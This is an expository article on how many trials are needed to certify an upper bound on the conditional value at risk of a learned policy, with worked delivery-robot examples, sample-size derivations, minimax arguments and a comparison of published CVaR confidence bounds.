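# How much data it takes to guarantee a limit on the tail risk of a learned policy

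## What does a tail-risk guarantee on a learned policy say?

A learned policy is a rule, usually produced by training on data, that a system uses to choose its actions or outputs. Examples include a warehouse robot's controller, a driving system and a language model. Developers mostly judge a policy by its average performance over many test runs. But an average can hide rare disasters, which are the main concern for a robot that works next to people.

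Tail-risk measures are numbers that describe only the bad end of the range of outcomes. They come from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, developed a practical way to minimize conditional value-at-risk, with portfolios of stocks and bonds in mind. Roboticists have since adopted the idea. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat the cost of a robot's whole run as a single random number and use statistics to bound its tail.

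A tail-risk guarantee has roughly this form: with 95 percent confidence, the worst 1 percent of this policy's runs have an average loss no higher than 0.1. To justify that statement, someone has to run the policy many times and record the loss from each run. The number of runs needed depends on what the statement means, which is easy to misread.

### Two policies with the same average

A trial is one complete run of the policy, such as one delivery by a robot, one episode in a simulator, or one prompt with its response. Each trial yields one loss, a number that is higher the worse the trial went. A run of ten thousand time steps is still one trial with one loss.

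Here are two invented policies for a delivery robot, with the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome of the run | Loss | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No incident | 0 | 0.804 | 0.876 |
| Delay | 0.05 | 0.192 | 0.120 |
| Dropped parcel | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Collision with a person | 1 | 0 | 0.004 |

Both policies have a mean loss of 0.01. Policy B causes fewer delays and never drops anything, but it hits someone in one run out of 250.

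The tail fraction, alpha, is the share of worst outcomes to look at. The value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the loss exceeds in at most a fraction alpha of trials. With alpha = 0.01, that limit is 1 percent of trials. Policy B's loss exceeds 0 in 12.4 percent of trials but exceeds 0.05 in only 0.4 percent, so its VaR is 0.05. Policy A's loss exceeds 0 in 19.6 percent of trials and 0.05 in 0.4 percent, so its VaR is also 0.05. VaR therefore does no better than the mean at telling the two policies apart.

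The conditional value at risk (CVaR, also called expected shortfall) is the average loss over the worst fraction alpha of runs. Policy B's worst 1 percent is made up of the 0.4 percent of runs that end in a collision and another 0.6 percent that are delayed, so its CVaR at the 1 percent level is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43. For Policy A, the same calculation gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07.

Delays make up 12 percent of Policy B's runs, but only 0.6 percentage points of that 12 fit into the tail. The delay loss is an atom (a single value with positive probability) that straddles the quantile, so the calculation has to split it. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) makes this splitting part of the definition of CVaR, which includes just enough of the atom to bring the tail up to its full probability. Averaging every loss at or above VaR instead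 gives 0.01/0.124, or about 0.08, for Policy B. This is below a limit of 0.1, even though the true CVaR is more than four times that limit. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR overstates the CVaR, giving 1.

The shortcut is harmless when losses vary continuously, an assumption Rockafellar and Uryasev made in 1999. The follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, removed it. The general version is the right one for learned policies because their losses are often pass-or-fail marks or grades on a short scale, in which case nearly all the probability is on atoms (single values with positive probability).

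### Three formulas for one number

There are three standard ways to write CVaR, and proofs about it switch between them freely.

The quantile form is an average of VaRs. Write VaR(u) for the value at risk at tail fraction u. Then

CVaR = (1/alpha) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to alpha.

For Policy B, VaR(u) is 1 for u below 0.004 and 0.05 for u from 0.004 to 0.01. The integral is 0.004 × 1 + 0.006 × 0.05 = 0.0043, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.43. The atom at 0.05 needs no special handling because the integral stops partway through it.

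The minimization form is the one that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced:

CVaR = the minimum over x of x + E[(X − x)+]/alpha.

Here X is the loss, E is the expected value, and (X − x)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold x, or zero if it doesn't. Raising x slightly increases the first term by the amount of the raise and reduces the second by that amount times P(X > x)/alpha. The expression therefore falls as long as the loss exceeds x in more than a fraction alpha of trials, and stops falling at VaR. For Policy B the expression is 1 at x = 0, falls to 0.05 + 0.004 × 0.95/0.01 = 0.43 at x = 0.05, and rises to 0.46 at x = 0.1. For Policy A the minimum is also at x = 0.05, where the expression is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

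Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that this form lets one compute CVaR without finding VaR first, and that with sampled data an average over the trials replaces the expected value. Because CVaR is the minimum of the expression over x, any x gives an upper bound on CVaR, though some bounds are useless. With x = 0, for example, the expression is the mean divided by alpha, which is 1 for both policies.

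In the reweighting form, an opponent multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight between 0 and 1/alpha, keeping the total probability at 1. CVaR is the highest mean loss the opponent can reach. With alpha = 0.01, the largest weight is 100. Against Policy B, the opponent gives collisions the full weight of 100, which raises their probability from 0.004 to 0.4. The remaining 0.6 goes to delays, at a weight of 5, and incident-free runs get nothing. The mean loss is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43, as before. Against Policy A, the highest mean loss the opponent can reach is 0.07. Rockafellar calls the set of permitted weights a risk envelope and shows that a whole class of risk measures arises in this way, each from its own envelope.

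(A warning about notation. For the worst 1 percent, Rockafellar and Uryasev write beta = 0.99, Vincent and colleagues write tau = 0.99, and others write alpha = 0.01. Specialists slip on this too. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, printed a quantile formula that, under their own definition of VaR, averages the best outcomes instead of the worst; Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, corrected it. Rockafellar's tutorial uses alpha for 0.99 almost throughout but prints the cap on the weights as 1/alpha, which fits only if alpha is 0.01.)

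### Why CVaR and not VaR

The main reason, as the table shows, is that VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. If Policy B's collisions were only scratches on a shelf, its VaR would still be 0.05.

VaR can also jump when the tail fraction, alpha, changes slightly. If alpha shrinks from 0.41 to 0.39 percent, Policy B's VaR rises from 0.05 to 1, while its CVaR rises only from about 0.98 to 1. CVaR changes continuously with alpha, from the mean loss when alpha is 1 up to the worst possible loss as alpha goes to 0.

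Coherence is a set of conditions on risk measures that Artzner and others proposed with banking regulation in mind. In Rockafellar's version, the risk of a constant loss is that constant; a policy whose loss is never higher than another's has no higher risk; doubling every loss doubles the risk; and the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. There is also a technical condition about limits. VaR breaks the rule about sums. Suppose two robots work independently and each has a collision, at loss 1, in 0.8 percent of shifts. Each robot alone has a VaR of 0 at alpha = 0.01, but at least one of them has a collision in about 1.6 percent of shifts, so the VaR of their combined loss is 1. CVaR satisfies this rule. In the example, it is 0.8 for each robot and about 1.01 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 1.6.

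For someone checking a single policy, the rule about sums is probably the less important of these reasons. VaR has the advantage that one can bound it from data without knowing how large a loss could get. But it is hard to defend when the concern is catastrophe, because it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are.

CVaR and VaR are both distortion risk measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles. The mean weights every quantile equally, CVaR puts equal weight on the worst fraction alpha and none elsewhere, and VaR puts all the weight on one quantile. A distortion risk measure is coherent when worse quantiles never get less weight than better ones, a condition that VaR fails. The family also includes mixtures, such as half the mean plus half the CVaR, which is 0.04 for Policy A and 0.22 for Policy B.

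### Alpha is about the policy, delta is about the test

Testing a real policy produces a list of losses, one per trial, rather than the table. A different batch of trials would have produced a different list, which introduces a second small probability that newcomers often confuse with alpha.

Alpha specifies which of the policy's runs to measure, here the worst 1 percent. Delta, the error probability, is how often the testing procedure may get that measurement wrong. If delta is 0.05 and a thousand laboratories each run the whole test on fresh trials, at most about 50 of them should get a number that is too low. Confidence is 1 minus delta. Alpha and delta can be set separately, so one could want 99.9 percent confidence about the worst 10 percent of runs, or 80 percent confidence about the worst 0.1 percent.

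An upper confidence bound links them. It is a number U that the tester computes from the data so that, with probability at least 1 − delta, U is at least the true CVaR. The tester chooses a limit c in advance and certifies the policy if U is at most c.

To prove this, suppose the policy's true CVaR is above c. The tester certifies the policy only if U is at or below c. U would then be below the true CVaR, which happens with probability at most delta. Vincent and colleagues state the result as a limit on the false acceptance rate, and it also covers limits on the mean, VaR and the probability of failure.

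The guarantee means that a policy whose tail risk is over the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The share of certified policies that are over the limit can be much higher than 5 percent. If developers submit 1,000 policies and 900 are over the limit, the test can pass an average of 45 of those and still meet the guarantee. If it passes 45 of them and 30 of the 100 good ones, 60 percent of the certified policies are over the limit.

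The guarantee also does not ensure that a good policy will pass. If no loss can exceed 1, a bound that always equals 1 is valid without any trials, but it can never certify a policy against a limit below 1. Trials are needed to make the bound tight enough for a good policy to pass.

### An estimate is not a guarantee

The obvious way to estimate CVaR is to average the worst 1 percent of the observed losses. With 100 trials, the estimate is the single largest loss. Policy B has a 0.996^100 chance, about 67 percent, of completing 100 trials without a collision, and the estimate is then almost certainly 0.05. A tester who approves policies with estimates below a limit of 0.1 would therefore approve Policy B about two times out of three.

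More trials fix this for Policy B, but not for a policy whose CVaR is closer to the limit. Suppose a policy fails in 0.11 percent of runs, with loss 1, and has no loss in the rest. Its CVaR is 0.11, slightly over the limit. With 1,000 trials, the estimate is the average of the ten largest losses, so the policy passes if it fails at most once. The probability of that is about 70 percent.

Adding error bars does not always help. The usual large-sample recipe adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate to get a 95 percent upper bound, with the standard error based on how much the observed losses above VaR vary. If Policy B has no collision in a batch, no loss exceeds 0.05, so the standard error is zero and the "95 percent" bound is 0.05. With 100 trials, the recipe fails about two thirds of the time. Its guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that its error rate approaches 5 percent as the number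 of trials n grows. A finite-sample guarantee holds at the n the tester actually has. Vincent and colleagues note that even for a simple failure probability, most common intervals, including the Wald and Wilson intervals, do not guarantee their stated confidence, while the Clopper–Pearson interval does.

Their own bounds are finite-sample and distribution-free, meaning they require no knowledge of the shape of the loss distribution. They tested the CVaR bound on a simulated swimming robot by drawing 100 runs, computing the bound, and comparing it with the true value, and they repeated this 1,000 times with delta at 0.2. The bound met the required confidence level. They report that some of the bounds on VaR and failure probability fell below the true value, as delta allows, but they report no such misses for CVaR. This suggests that the CVaR bound was looser than necessary. The tail fraction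 was 0.3, so each batch had about 30 runs in the tail, which is a much easier test than a tail of 1 percent.

### The basic setting and the standard case

The guarantee rests on four assumptions. First, the policy is fixed, so it isn't retrained during the test or chosen from several candidates because it did well on these same trials. Second, the trials are independent. A thousand runs in one afternoon with the same faulty wheel don't count as a thousand independent trials. Third, test conditions have the same distribution as conditions of use. If the test uses a simulator, the simulator must match reality exactly, which Vincent and colleagues concede never quite holds. Fourth, no loss can exceed a ceiling B that is known in advance. Without this or some similar knowledge about the losses, no finite-sample upper bound on CVaR is possible.

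The bounds that Vincent and colleagues use depend only on the losses and assume nothing about the policy's inner workings. A policy for a robot hand with 20 joints therefore needs no more trials than one for a thermostat if the ceiling, alpha, delta and distribution of losses are the same.

We compare methods using a standard case in which losses lie between 0 and 1, alpha is 0.01, the limit c is 0.1 and delta is 0.05. The tester wants 95 percent confidence that the worst 1 percent of runs have an average loss of at most 0.1. Policy A meets that limit and Policy B does not.

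If a policy's runs either succeed with loss 0 or fail with loss 1, and the probability of failure p is at most 0.01, its CVaR is 100p. Keeping CVaR at or below 0.1 then means failing in no more than one run in a thousand.

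## Why do tail guarantees need so many trials?

To learn about a rare event, a tester needs to run enough trials for it to occur, or enough that its absence would be surprising. This is easiest to see when each trial either passes or fails. Most of the arithmetic for that case also applies to VaR and, with more trials, to CVaR.

### When every trial passes

Suppose a policy fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. All n trials then pass with probability (1 − p)^n. After a clean record, the tester wants to conclude that the failure rate is at most some limit p0. A policy whose failure rate is above p0 gets a clean record with probability less than (1 − p0)^n, so the conclusion respects the error probability delta if

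(1 − p0)^n ≤ delta, which is the same as n ≥ ln(delta)/ln(1 − p0).

With delta = 0.05, guaranteeing a limit of 5 percent takes 59 clean trials, a limit of 1 percent takes 299, and a limit of 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

The rule of three gives a quick estimate of n. For small p0, ln(1 − p0) is close to −p0, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p0. Conversely, n clean trials show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. A hundred clean trials therefore support a limit of about 3 percent, but not a much lower limit.

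A limit ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer, because the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of 1/delta, where delta is one minus the confidence level. For a limit of 0.1 percent, 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 trials, 99 percent takes 4,603, and 99.9 percent takes 6,905.

A policy that fails in 0.11 percent of runs has an 11 percent chance of passing 2,000 trials in a row. If it does, its record is identical to that of a policy that never fails, so no analysis of that record alone can distinguish the two.

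### When some trials fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound also applies when some trials fail. If k of n trials fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is the largest rate q for which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least delta. When k = 0, this is the largest q for which (1 − q)^n is at least delta, as calculated above.

The bound falls below the true failure rate only when the number of failures is so low that a count that low or lower has probability less than delta at the true rate. The bound is therefore wrong with probability less than delta, as the guarantee requires. Vincent and colleagues derive this bound for robot rollouts and note that only methods that add artificial randomness can improve on it.

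Three failures in 2,995 trials give an observed failure rate of 0.1 percent and an upper bound of 0.26 percent. To get the bound down to 0.1 percent, a tester needs 4,742 trials if one fails and 6,294 if two fail.

The tester has to choose n and the permitted number of failures in advance, because adding trials after a failure gives the policy a second chance to pass. Suppose the tester runs 2,995 trials and accepts the policy if none fail. If exactly one fails, the tester runs 1,747 more and accepts the policy if those are all clean, for a total of one failure in 4,742. A policy right at the limit would then pass with a probability of 5.0 percent on the first attempt plus 2.6 percent on the second, or 7.6 percent altogether. The tester would have to make each stage stricter to keep the total at 5 percent.

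### The same count bounds a quantile

At alpha = 0.01, each trial has at least a 1 percent chance of a loss at or above VaR. The probability that 299 trials all have losses below VaR is therefore at most 0.99^299, just under 5 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, the largest of the 299 losses is an upper bound on VaR. The tester doesn't need to know which losses reached VaR to use this bound.

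The largest loss may be an outlier, so with more data it is better to use a lower one. The second-largest loss is a valid bound once there are 473 trials. In general, the tester sorts the losses and uses the binomial distribution to find the lowest one that is still a valid bound. The sorted losses are known as order statistics. Vincent and colleagues trace this bound to 1945 and suspect that many practitioners don't know it.

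Vincent and colleagues also point out that a tester can check a requirement such as "the loss stays below 0.1 in at least 99 percent of runs" with either calculation. The tester can bound VaR and compare the bound with 0.1, or count every loss above 0.1 as a failure and bound the failure rate. Both methods need the same minimum number of trials.

This argument uses only the ranks of the losses, so it needs no ceiling on their size. If the largest loss were a million instead of 1, the bound would change but the proof would still hold. An upper bound on CVaR does require a ceiling or similar knowledge, because a sufficiently rare and large loss can push CVaR above any proposed bound and still be unlikely to appear in the trials. For example, adding a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of a million to any policy raises its CVaR at alpha = 0.01 by about 100, yet 99.7 percent of batches of 2,995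 trials would not include that loss.

### The minimum for CVaR

A bound on CVaR becomes possible once losses have a ceiling B. We can derive the minimum number of trials it needs from the definition of a valid guarantee alone, so this minimum applies to every CVaR bound.

Consider policies whose loss is 0 on success and B on failure, with failure probability p. If p is at most alpha, the worst fraction alpha of runs contains all the failures, and zeros fill the rest, so the average is pB/alpha. If p is larger than alpha, the tail consists entirely of failures and the average is B. Therefore

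CVaR = B × min(1, p/alpha).

In *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, Mansouri (2026) derives the same value from the minimization form of CVaR when p is at most alpha. For a limit c below B, such a policy exceeds the limit exactly when p is greater than c × alpha/B.

Now take any procedure that certifies CVaR ≤ c after n trials with zero loss. Give it a policy whose failure rate p is slightly above c × alpha/B. This policy is over the limit, but with probability (1 − p)^n it produces n zeros and the procedure certifies it. The guarantee allows that with probability at most delta. Since p can be as close to c × alpha/B as one likes, the procedure is valid only if

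(1 − c × alpha/B)^n ≤ delta.

(A procedure could also toss a coin and certify only some of the clean records. It could then use fewer trials, but it would turn away perfect policies.)

In the standard case, c × alpha/B is 0.1 × 0.01/1 = 0.001. Since 0.999^2994 = 0.05001 and 0.999^2995 = 0.04996, the minimum is 2,995 trials. That is about ten times the 299 trials needed to show that VaR is at most 0.1 at the same alpha and delta. CVaR takes more trials because the tester has to rule out rarer events: losses of 1 push the tail average over the limit if they occur in more than 0.1 percent of runs, while VaR exceeds 0.1 only if losses above 0.1 occur in more than 1 percent of runs.

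The same number of trials is also enough when every observed loss is zero, even if losses could fall anywhere between 0 and B. CVaR is at most the mean loss divided by alpha, and the mean loss is at most B times the probability of a nonzero loss. A policy with CVaR above c must therefore have a nonzero loss with probability greater than c × alpha/B, so the earlier pass-or-fail argument applies.

However, few real policies will complete 2,995 trials without any loss. Policy A from the delivery example has a CVaR of 0.07 and should pass, but it has a small loss in almost a fifth of its runs. Certifying it requires a bound that uses the sizes of the losses, and the known bounds of this kind need more data.

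For small c × alpha/B, the minimum number of trials is roughly (B/(c × alpha)) × ln(1/delta). Changing one number in the standard case changes this minimum as follows.

| Change to the standard case | Minimum number of trials |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2,995 |
| Tail fraction 0.1 instead of 0.01 | 299 |
| Tail fraction 0.001 | 29,956 |
| Limit 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 598 |
| Limit 0.01 | 29,956 |
| Loss ceiling 10 instead of 1 | 29,956 |
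| Error probability 0.01 instead of 0.05 | 4,603 |

The loss ceiling row is perhaps surprising. If the tester can only guarantee that losses stay below 10, the minimum number of trials is ten times higher, even if no loss ever comes near 10. Proving a tighter ceiling may therefore save many trials.

Multiplying n by alpha gives roughly the number of trials that land in the tail, which Mansouri calls the effective tail sample size. It is about 30 in the standard case and stays at about 30 when alpha is 0.1 or 0.001. This is because the tester needs a fixed amount of evidence about the tail, and collecting it takes more trials when the tail is thinner. In the standard case, the other 99 percent of the trials mostly help to locate where the tail begins.

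### How far off an estimate can be

Clean records are a special case. In general the tester has a list of assorted losses and computes the plug-in estimate, which is the CVaR of the observed losses treated as if they were the whole distribution. For large n, its error is approximately normal with mean zero and variance

Var((X − VaR)+)/(n × alpha²),

where (X − VaR)+ is again the excess of the loss over VaR. Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, prove this for the lower tail, where the worst outcomes are the smallest numbers. They don't require a smooth density at the quantile, as earlier proofs did.

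The formula follows fairly directly from the minimization form. The estimate is the minimum, over thresholds x, of x plus 1/alpha times the average observed excess over x. This expression is flat near its minimum, so a small error in locating VaR hardly affects the estimate. Most of the estimate's error therefore comes from the average excess over the true VaR. The factor 1/alpha magnifies that error, by 100 times when alpha is 0.01.

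How bad this is depends on the distribution. Suppose losses are exponential with mean 1, so that each extra unit of loss makes an outcome about 2.7 times rarer. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the excess over VaR, when there is any, is also exponential with mean 1. The excess is nonzero with probability alpha, so it has mean alpha, mean square 2 × alpha, and variance 2 × alpha − alpha². Dividing the variance by alpha² gives 2/alpha − 1.

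At alpha = 0.05, the variance of the CVaR estimate from n trials is about 39/n, compared with 1/n for the mean loss. Estimating the mean to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes 1.96² × 1/0.1², or about 384 trials. CVaR takes 39 times as many, about 15,000. This comparison requires more relative precision for CVaR, which is about 4 here, than for the mean, which is 1. Estimating each to within 10 percent of its own value takes about 940 trials for CVaR and still 384 for the mean.

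When the tail is thin, CVaR can take fewer trials to estimate than the mean. If losses are uniform between 0 and 1, the worst 5 percent all lie between 0.95 and 1, so their average varies little from sample to sample. The same calculation gives a variance of alpha/3 − alpha²/4, which is 0.016 at alpha = 0.05, compared with 0.083 for the mean. Estimating CVaR to within 0.01 then takes about 616 trials, against 3,200 for the mean.

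*Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (Bartl and Eckstein, 2024) gives the corresponding standard deviation for several common distributions. The table lists the squares of three of those values for alpha = 0.01 and adds the uniform case.

| Distribution of the loss | Variance per trial, mean | Variance per trial, CVaR | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.083 | 0.0033 | 0.04 |
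| Normal with variance 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1 | 199 | 199 |
| Lognormal (the exponential of a standard normal) | 4.7 | 6,700 | 1,400 |

The ratio is the number of trials needed to estimate CVaR divided by the number needed to estimate the mean to the same absolute error. A tester who knew that losses were uniformly distributed could run fewer trials. Testers usually don't know the shape of the far tail, so they need a distribution-free guarantee, which has to allow for the rare total failures described in the previous derivation.

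A ceiling on the loss limits the variance of the excess over VaR. The excess is at most B and is nonzero in at most a fraction alpha of trials, so its variance is at most alpha × B². For large n, the standard error of the estimate is then at most about B/√(n × alpha). In the standard case with 2,995 trials, this bound is 0.18, which is larger than the limit of 0.1.

The normal approximation also requires VaR to vary continuously with alpha at the chosen level, as Bartl and Eckstein emphasise. If a policy has loss 1 in exactly 1 percent of runs and loss 0 in the rest, its CVaR at alpha = 0.01 is 1. The estimate from n runs is the number of failures divided by n × alpha, capped at 1, so it is too low in nearly half of all batches and never too high. A normal distribution centred on the true value does not describe this one-sided error, however large n is.

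Even when VaR is continuous, it may change very fast with alpha. Bartl and Eckstein show that this adds an error which shrinks in proportion to 1/n but can swamp the usual 1/√n error until n is large. They also mention a realistic situation from finance, with 250 observations and alpha = 0.01. Only about three observations then lie in the tail, and they say plainly that methods with no assumptions about its shape must fail. (Their own improved estimator is for losses with heavy tails, which raise separate difficulties.)

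### Why the estimate is too low on average

The plug-in estimate also tends to be too low. For any threshold x fixed in advance, x plus the average observed excess over x divided by alpha is an unbiased estimate of its true value, and the true CVaR is the smallest of these true values over all x. The plug-in estimate uses whichever x gives the smallest result in the observed batch, so the choice partly reflects chance variation. The average of the smallest values can't be higher than the smallest of the averages, so the expected estimate is at most the true CVaR.

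Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the expected estimate falls short of the true value by at most a constant times B/√(n × alpha), and that losses of either 0 or B can produce a shortfall of this order. For the policy that fails in exactly 1 percent of runs, with 1,000 trials and alpha = 0.01, the expected estimate is about 0.88, while the true value is 1. If quantiles change smoothly with alpha, the shortfall is much smaller and shrinks like 1/n.

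Correcting the bias would not prevent false approvals. The policy that fails in 0.11 percent of runs passes a 1,000-trial estimate about 70 percent of the time, even though its estimate is almost exactly right on average. The less common batches with two or more failures overestimate the failure rate, which offsets the underestimates from the other batches.

In practice, the two effects appear together. In the experiments in *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020), plug-in estimates of financial risk were typically too low, especially with small samples or heavy tails. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop and Godin, 2021) likewise reports that averaging the sample works poorly at extreme levels because so few data points lie above VaR.

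### Could a better estimator avoid the cost?

For bounded losses, a smarter method than the plug-in estimate can reduce the number of trials needed in the worst case by only a constant factor. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve, where a method's worst-case error is its average error on the distribution where it does worst. For CVaR with losses between 0 and B, the minimax error is of order B/√(n × alpha), up to the trivial maximum of B, and the plug-in estimate already achieves this order.

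The proof that no method does better compares two policies that are hard to tell apart. Suppose alpha is 0.01 and the tester has 10,000 trials. One policy fails in 0.5 percent of runs and the other in 0.57 percent, and every failure has loss 1. Their CVaRs are 0.50 and 0.57. The tester expects 50 failures from one and 57 from the other, but each count typically varies by about 7 between batches, so a batch with 54 failures could easily have come from either policy.

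This holds for every way of analysing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence a trial provides, on average, for one distribution over another. Here it is about 0.000045 per trial, or 0.45 for the whole batch. A standard inequality then implies that any rule for guessing which policy produced the batch is wrong at least 26 percent of the time for at least one of the policies. If some estimator were almost always within 0.035 of the true CVaR, guessing the policy whose CVaR was closer to the estimate would almost always be right, which contradicts that bound. This reduction from estimating to guessing is called Le Cam's method. With four times as many trials, the same argument works for a gap half as wide, so the error limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials.

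The factor of 1/alpha arises because a small difference in failure rate can change CVaR a lot while providing little evidence per trial. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, give the argument in its simplest form. If two policies have failure rates near alpha that differ by a small amount e, their CVaRs differ by about e/alpha, but each trial provides evidence only of order e²/alpha for telling them apart. If D is the gap in CVaR, then e is about alpha × D, so the evidence per trial is of order alpha × D², and telling the policies apart takes on the order of 1/(alpha × D²) trials. For two policies with failure rates near one half whose mean losses differ by D, it takes on the order of 1/D² trials.

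Wang and colleagues study a learner that repeatedly chooses among A options and wants the one with the best CVaR. They measure regret, the total CVaR lost by choosing worse options. Over K rounds, the unavoidable regret is of order √(A × K/alpha), compared with √(A × K) when only the mean matters.

As the allowed error shrinks, the number of samples needed grows at the same rate for CVaR as for the mean. *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* (2023) proves that, for systems that incur costs as they move between states, estimating the mean, VaR or CVaR to within e takes on the order of 1/e² samples. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also uses Le Cam's method with pass-or-fail outcomes to get a lower bound for CVaR.

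Mansouri gives the complete rate for a single CVaR, with matching upper and lower bounds, and adds a term for differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a published result. The paper is a 2026 preprint, so the privacy results deserve some caution, but the rate without the privacy term rests on the two-policy argument and is easy to check.

One trial can move the plug-in estimate by as much as B/(n × alpha). With 1,000 trials in the standard case, that is 0.1, so a single collision can account for the entire limit. To hide whether that collision happened, the tester has to add noise of about B/(n × alpha) divided by a privacy parameter, which is smaller when privacy is stricter. With 10,000 trials and a privacy parameter of 0.1, the sampling error and the privacy noise are both around 0.1, ignoring constants. Privacy matters if each trial is, say, a patient's record,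 but probably not if the trials are of simulated robots.

Setting the minimax rate, B/√(n × alpha), equal to 0.1 gives n = 10,000, which is more than 2,995. The minimax rate gives a larger number because it describes the hardest distributions, in which failures are common enough to make the count very noisy. With 2,995 trials, the standard error is 0.13 for a pass-or-fail policy whose CVaR is 0.5, but only 0.058 for one whose CVaR is 0.1. Checking a policy against a small limit c can therefore take a number of trials proportional to B/(c × alpha), while estimating an arbitrary CVaR to within c takes one proportional to B²/(c² × alpha). Both numbers are inversely proportional to alpha.

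Training needs many examples for the same reason testing does. Levy and colleagues consider an algorithm that adjusts a policy's parameters to minimize CVaR, drawing one random example at a time. Suppose the loss is convex in the parameters and changes by at most G per unit of parameter change, and the parameters lie within a distance R of a starting point. To get within e of the lowest achievable CVaR, any algorithm needs on the order of (G × R)²/(alpha × e²) examples in the worst case. The proof again uses two distributions that give a rare outcome slightly different probabilities, both near alpha. The bound holds even with a single parameter, and even if every example reveals the loss for all parameter values. Faster computers or better gradients therefore can't remove the factor of 1/alpha, because they don't add information about the tail.

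### A good policy can easily fail the test

The power of a test is the chance that a good policy passes it. The counts so far take no account of power.

Suppose a pass-or-fail policy fails in 0.05 percent of runs. In the standard case its CVaR is 0.05, half the limit, so the policy is acceptable. But it passes the 2,995-trial test only if it has no failures, which happens with probability 0.9995^2995, or about 22 percent. The tester would therefore reject it more than three times out of four. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a policy would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 runs, far stricter than the required once in 1,000.

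A test can make a good policy more likely to pass by allowing some failures and running more trials. For each permitted number of failures, the Clopper–Pearson calculation gives the number of trials needed to limit the chance of a false certificate to 5 percent. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that a good policy passes.

| Failures permitted | Trials needed | Chance of passing at half the permitted failure rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
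| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 4 | about 9,150 | 52% | over 99% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | nearly 100% |
| 17 | about 25,500 | 90% | nearly 100% |

A policy that fails at half the permitted rate thus needs about 25,500 trials to have a 90 percent chance of passing, more than eight times the minimum. The usual normal approximation gives 26,000. In 25,500 trials, the expected number of failures is 25.5 at the permitted rate and 12.75 at half that rate. A cutoff of 17 failures is the lowest that makes it rare enough both to pass a policy at the permitted rate and to reject one at half that rate.

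The number of trials to plan therefore depends on how good the developers think the policy is. If they expect it to fail once in 10,000 runs, allowing one failure in 4,742 trials is a sensible design. If they expect it to be only twice as good as the limit requires, it will probably fail more than once under that design, and the test won't guarantee the limit. At one minute per run on a single simulator, 2,995 trials take about two days and 25,500 take almost eighteen days. Simulators can run in parallel, but tests on a physical robot that someone has to reset after every run are harder to speed up.

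## How many trials do the known confidence bounds for CVaR require?

In the standard case, no valid method can guarantee the limit with fewer than 2,995 trials, even if every loss is zero. In that zero-loss case, one known bound requires about 12,700 trials, another 205,000 and another 1.5 million.

Unless stated otherwise, the counts below are for the standard case, with alpha at 0.01 and the limit at 0.1. A clean record is the easiest to certify, so we also test each bound on a harder one. Suppose Policy A from the delivery example, whose CVaR is 0.07, produces each outcome exactly as often as its probabilities predict. The plug-in estimate is then 0.07, and a bound certifies the policy if it adds no more than 0.03 to that estimate.

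### Adding a margin to the estimate

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, credit Brown (2007) with the first bounds of this kind. Brown's upper bound is the plug-in estimate plus a margin:

CVaR ≤ estimate + B × √(5 ln(3/delta)/(alpha × n)), with probability at least 1 − delta.

For a clean record, the CVaR estimate is zero, so the margin can be at most 0.1, which requires about 205,000 trials. For Policy A, the margin can be at most 0.03, which requires about 2.3 million trials.

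The margin shrinks like 1/√(n × alpha), the best rate possible in the worst case. This rate comes from the number of trials in the tail. If losses vary continuously, each trial exceeds VaR with probability exactly alpha, so about n × alpha trials do. Given how many there are, their losses are independent draws from the worst fraction alpha of outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m such losses is usually within about B/√m of CVaR, and here m is about n × alpha. The number of trials in the tail also varies by chance, which adds an error of the same order.

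Brown's bound assumes continuous losses, but a learned policy's losses are often not continuous. The tester can easily fix this by adding a random amount, say between 0 and 0.0001, to every loss. The new losses are continuous, their CVaR is no lower than the original, and the ceiling rises by only 0.0001.

Brown also gave a lower confidence bound with a worse dependence on alpha, which Wang and Gao (2010) corrected by improving the analysis. A lower bound can show that a policy is dangerous, but certification uses only the upper bound, so their improvement does not change the 205,000 figure.

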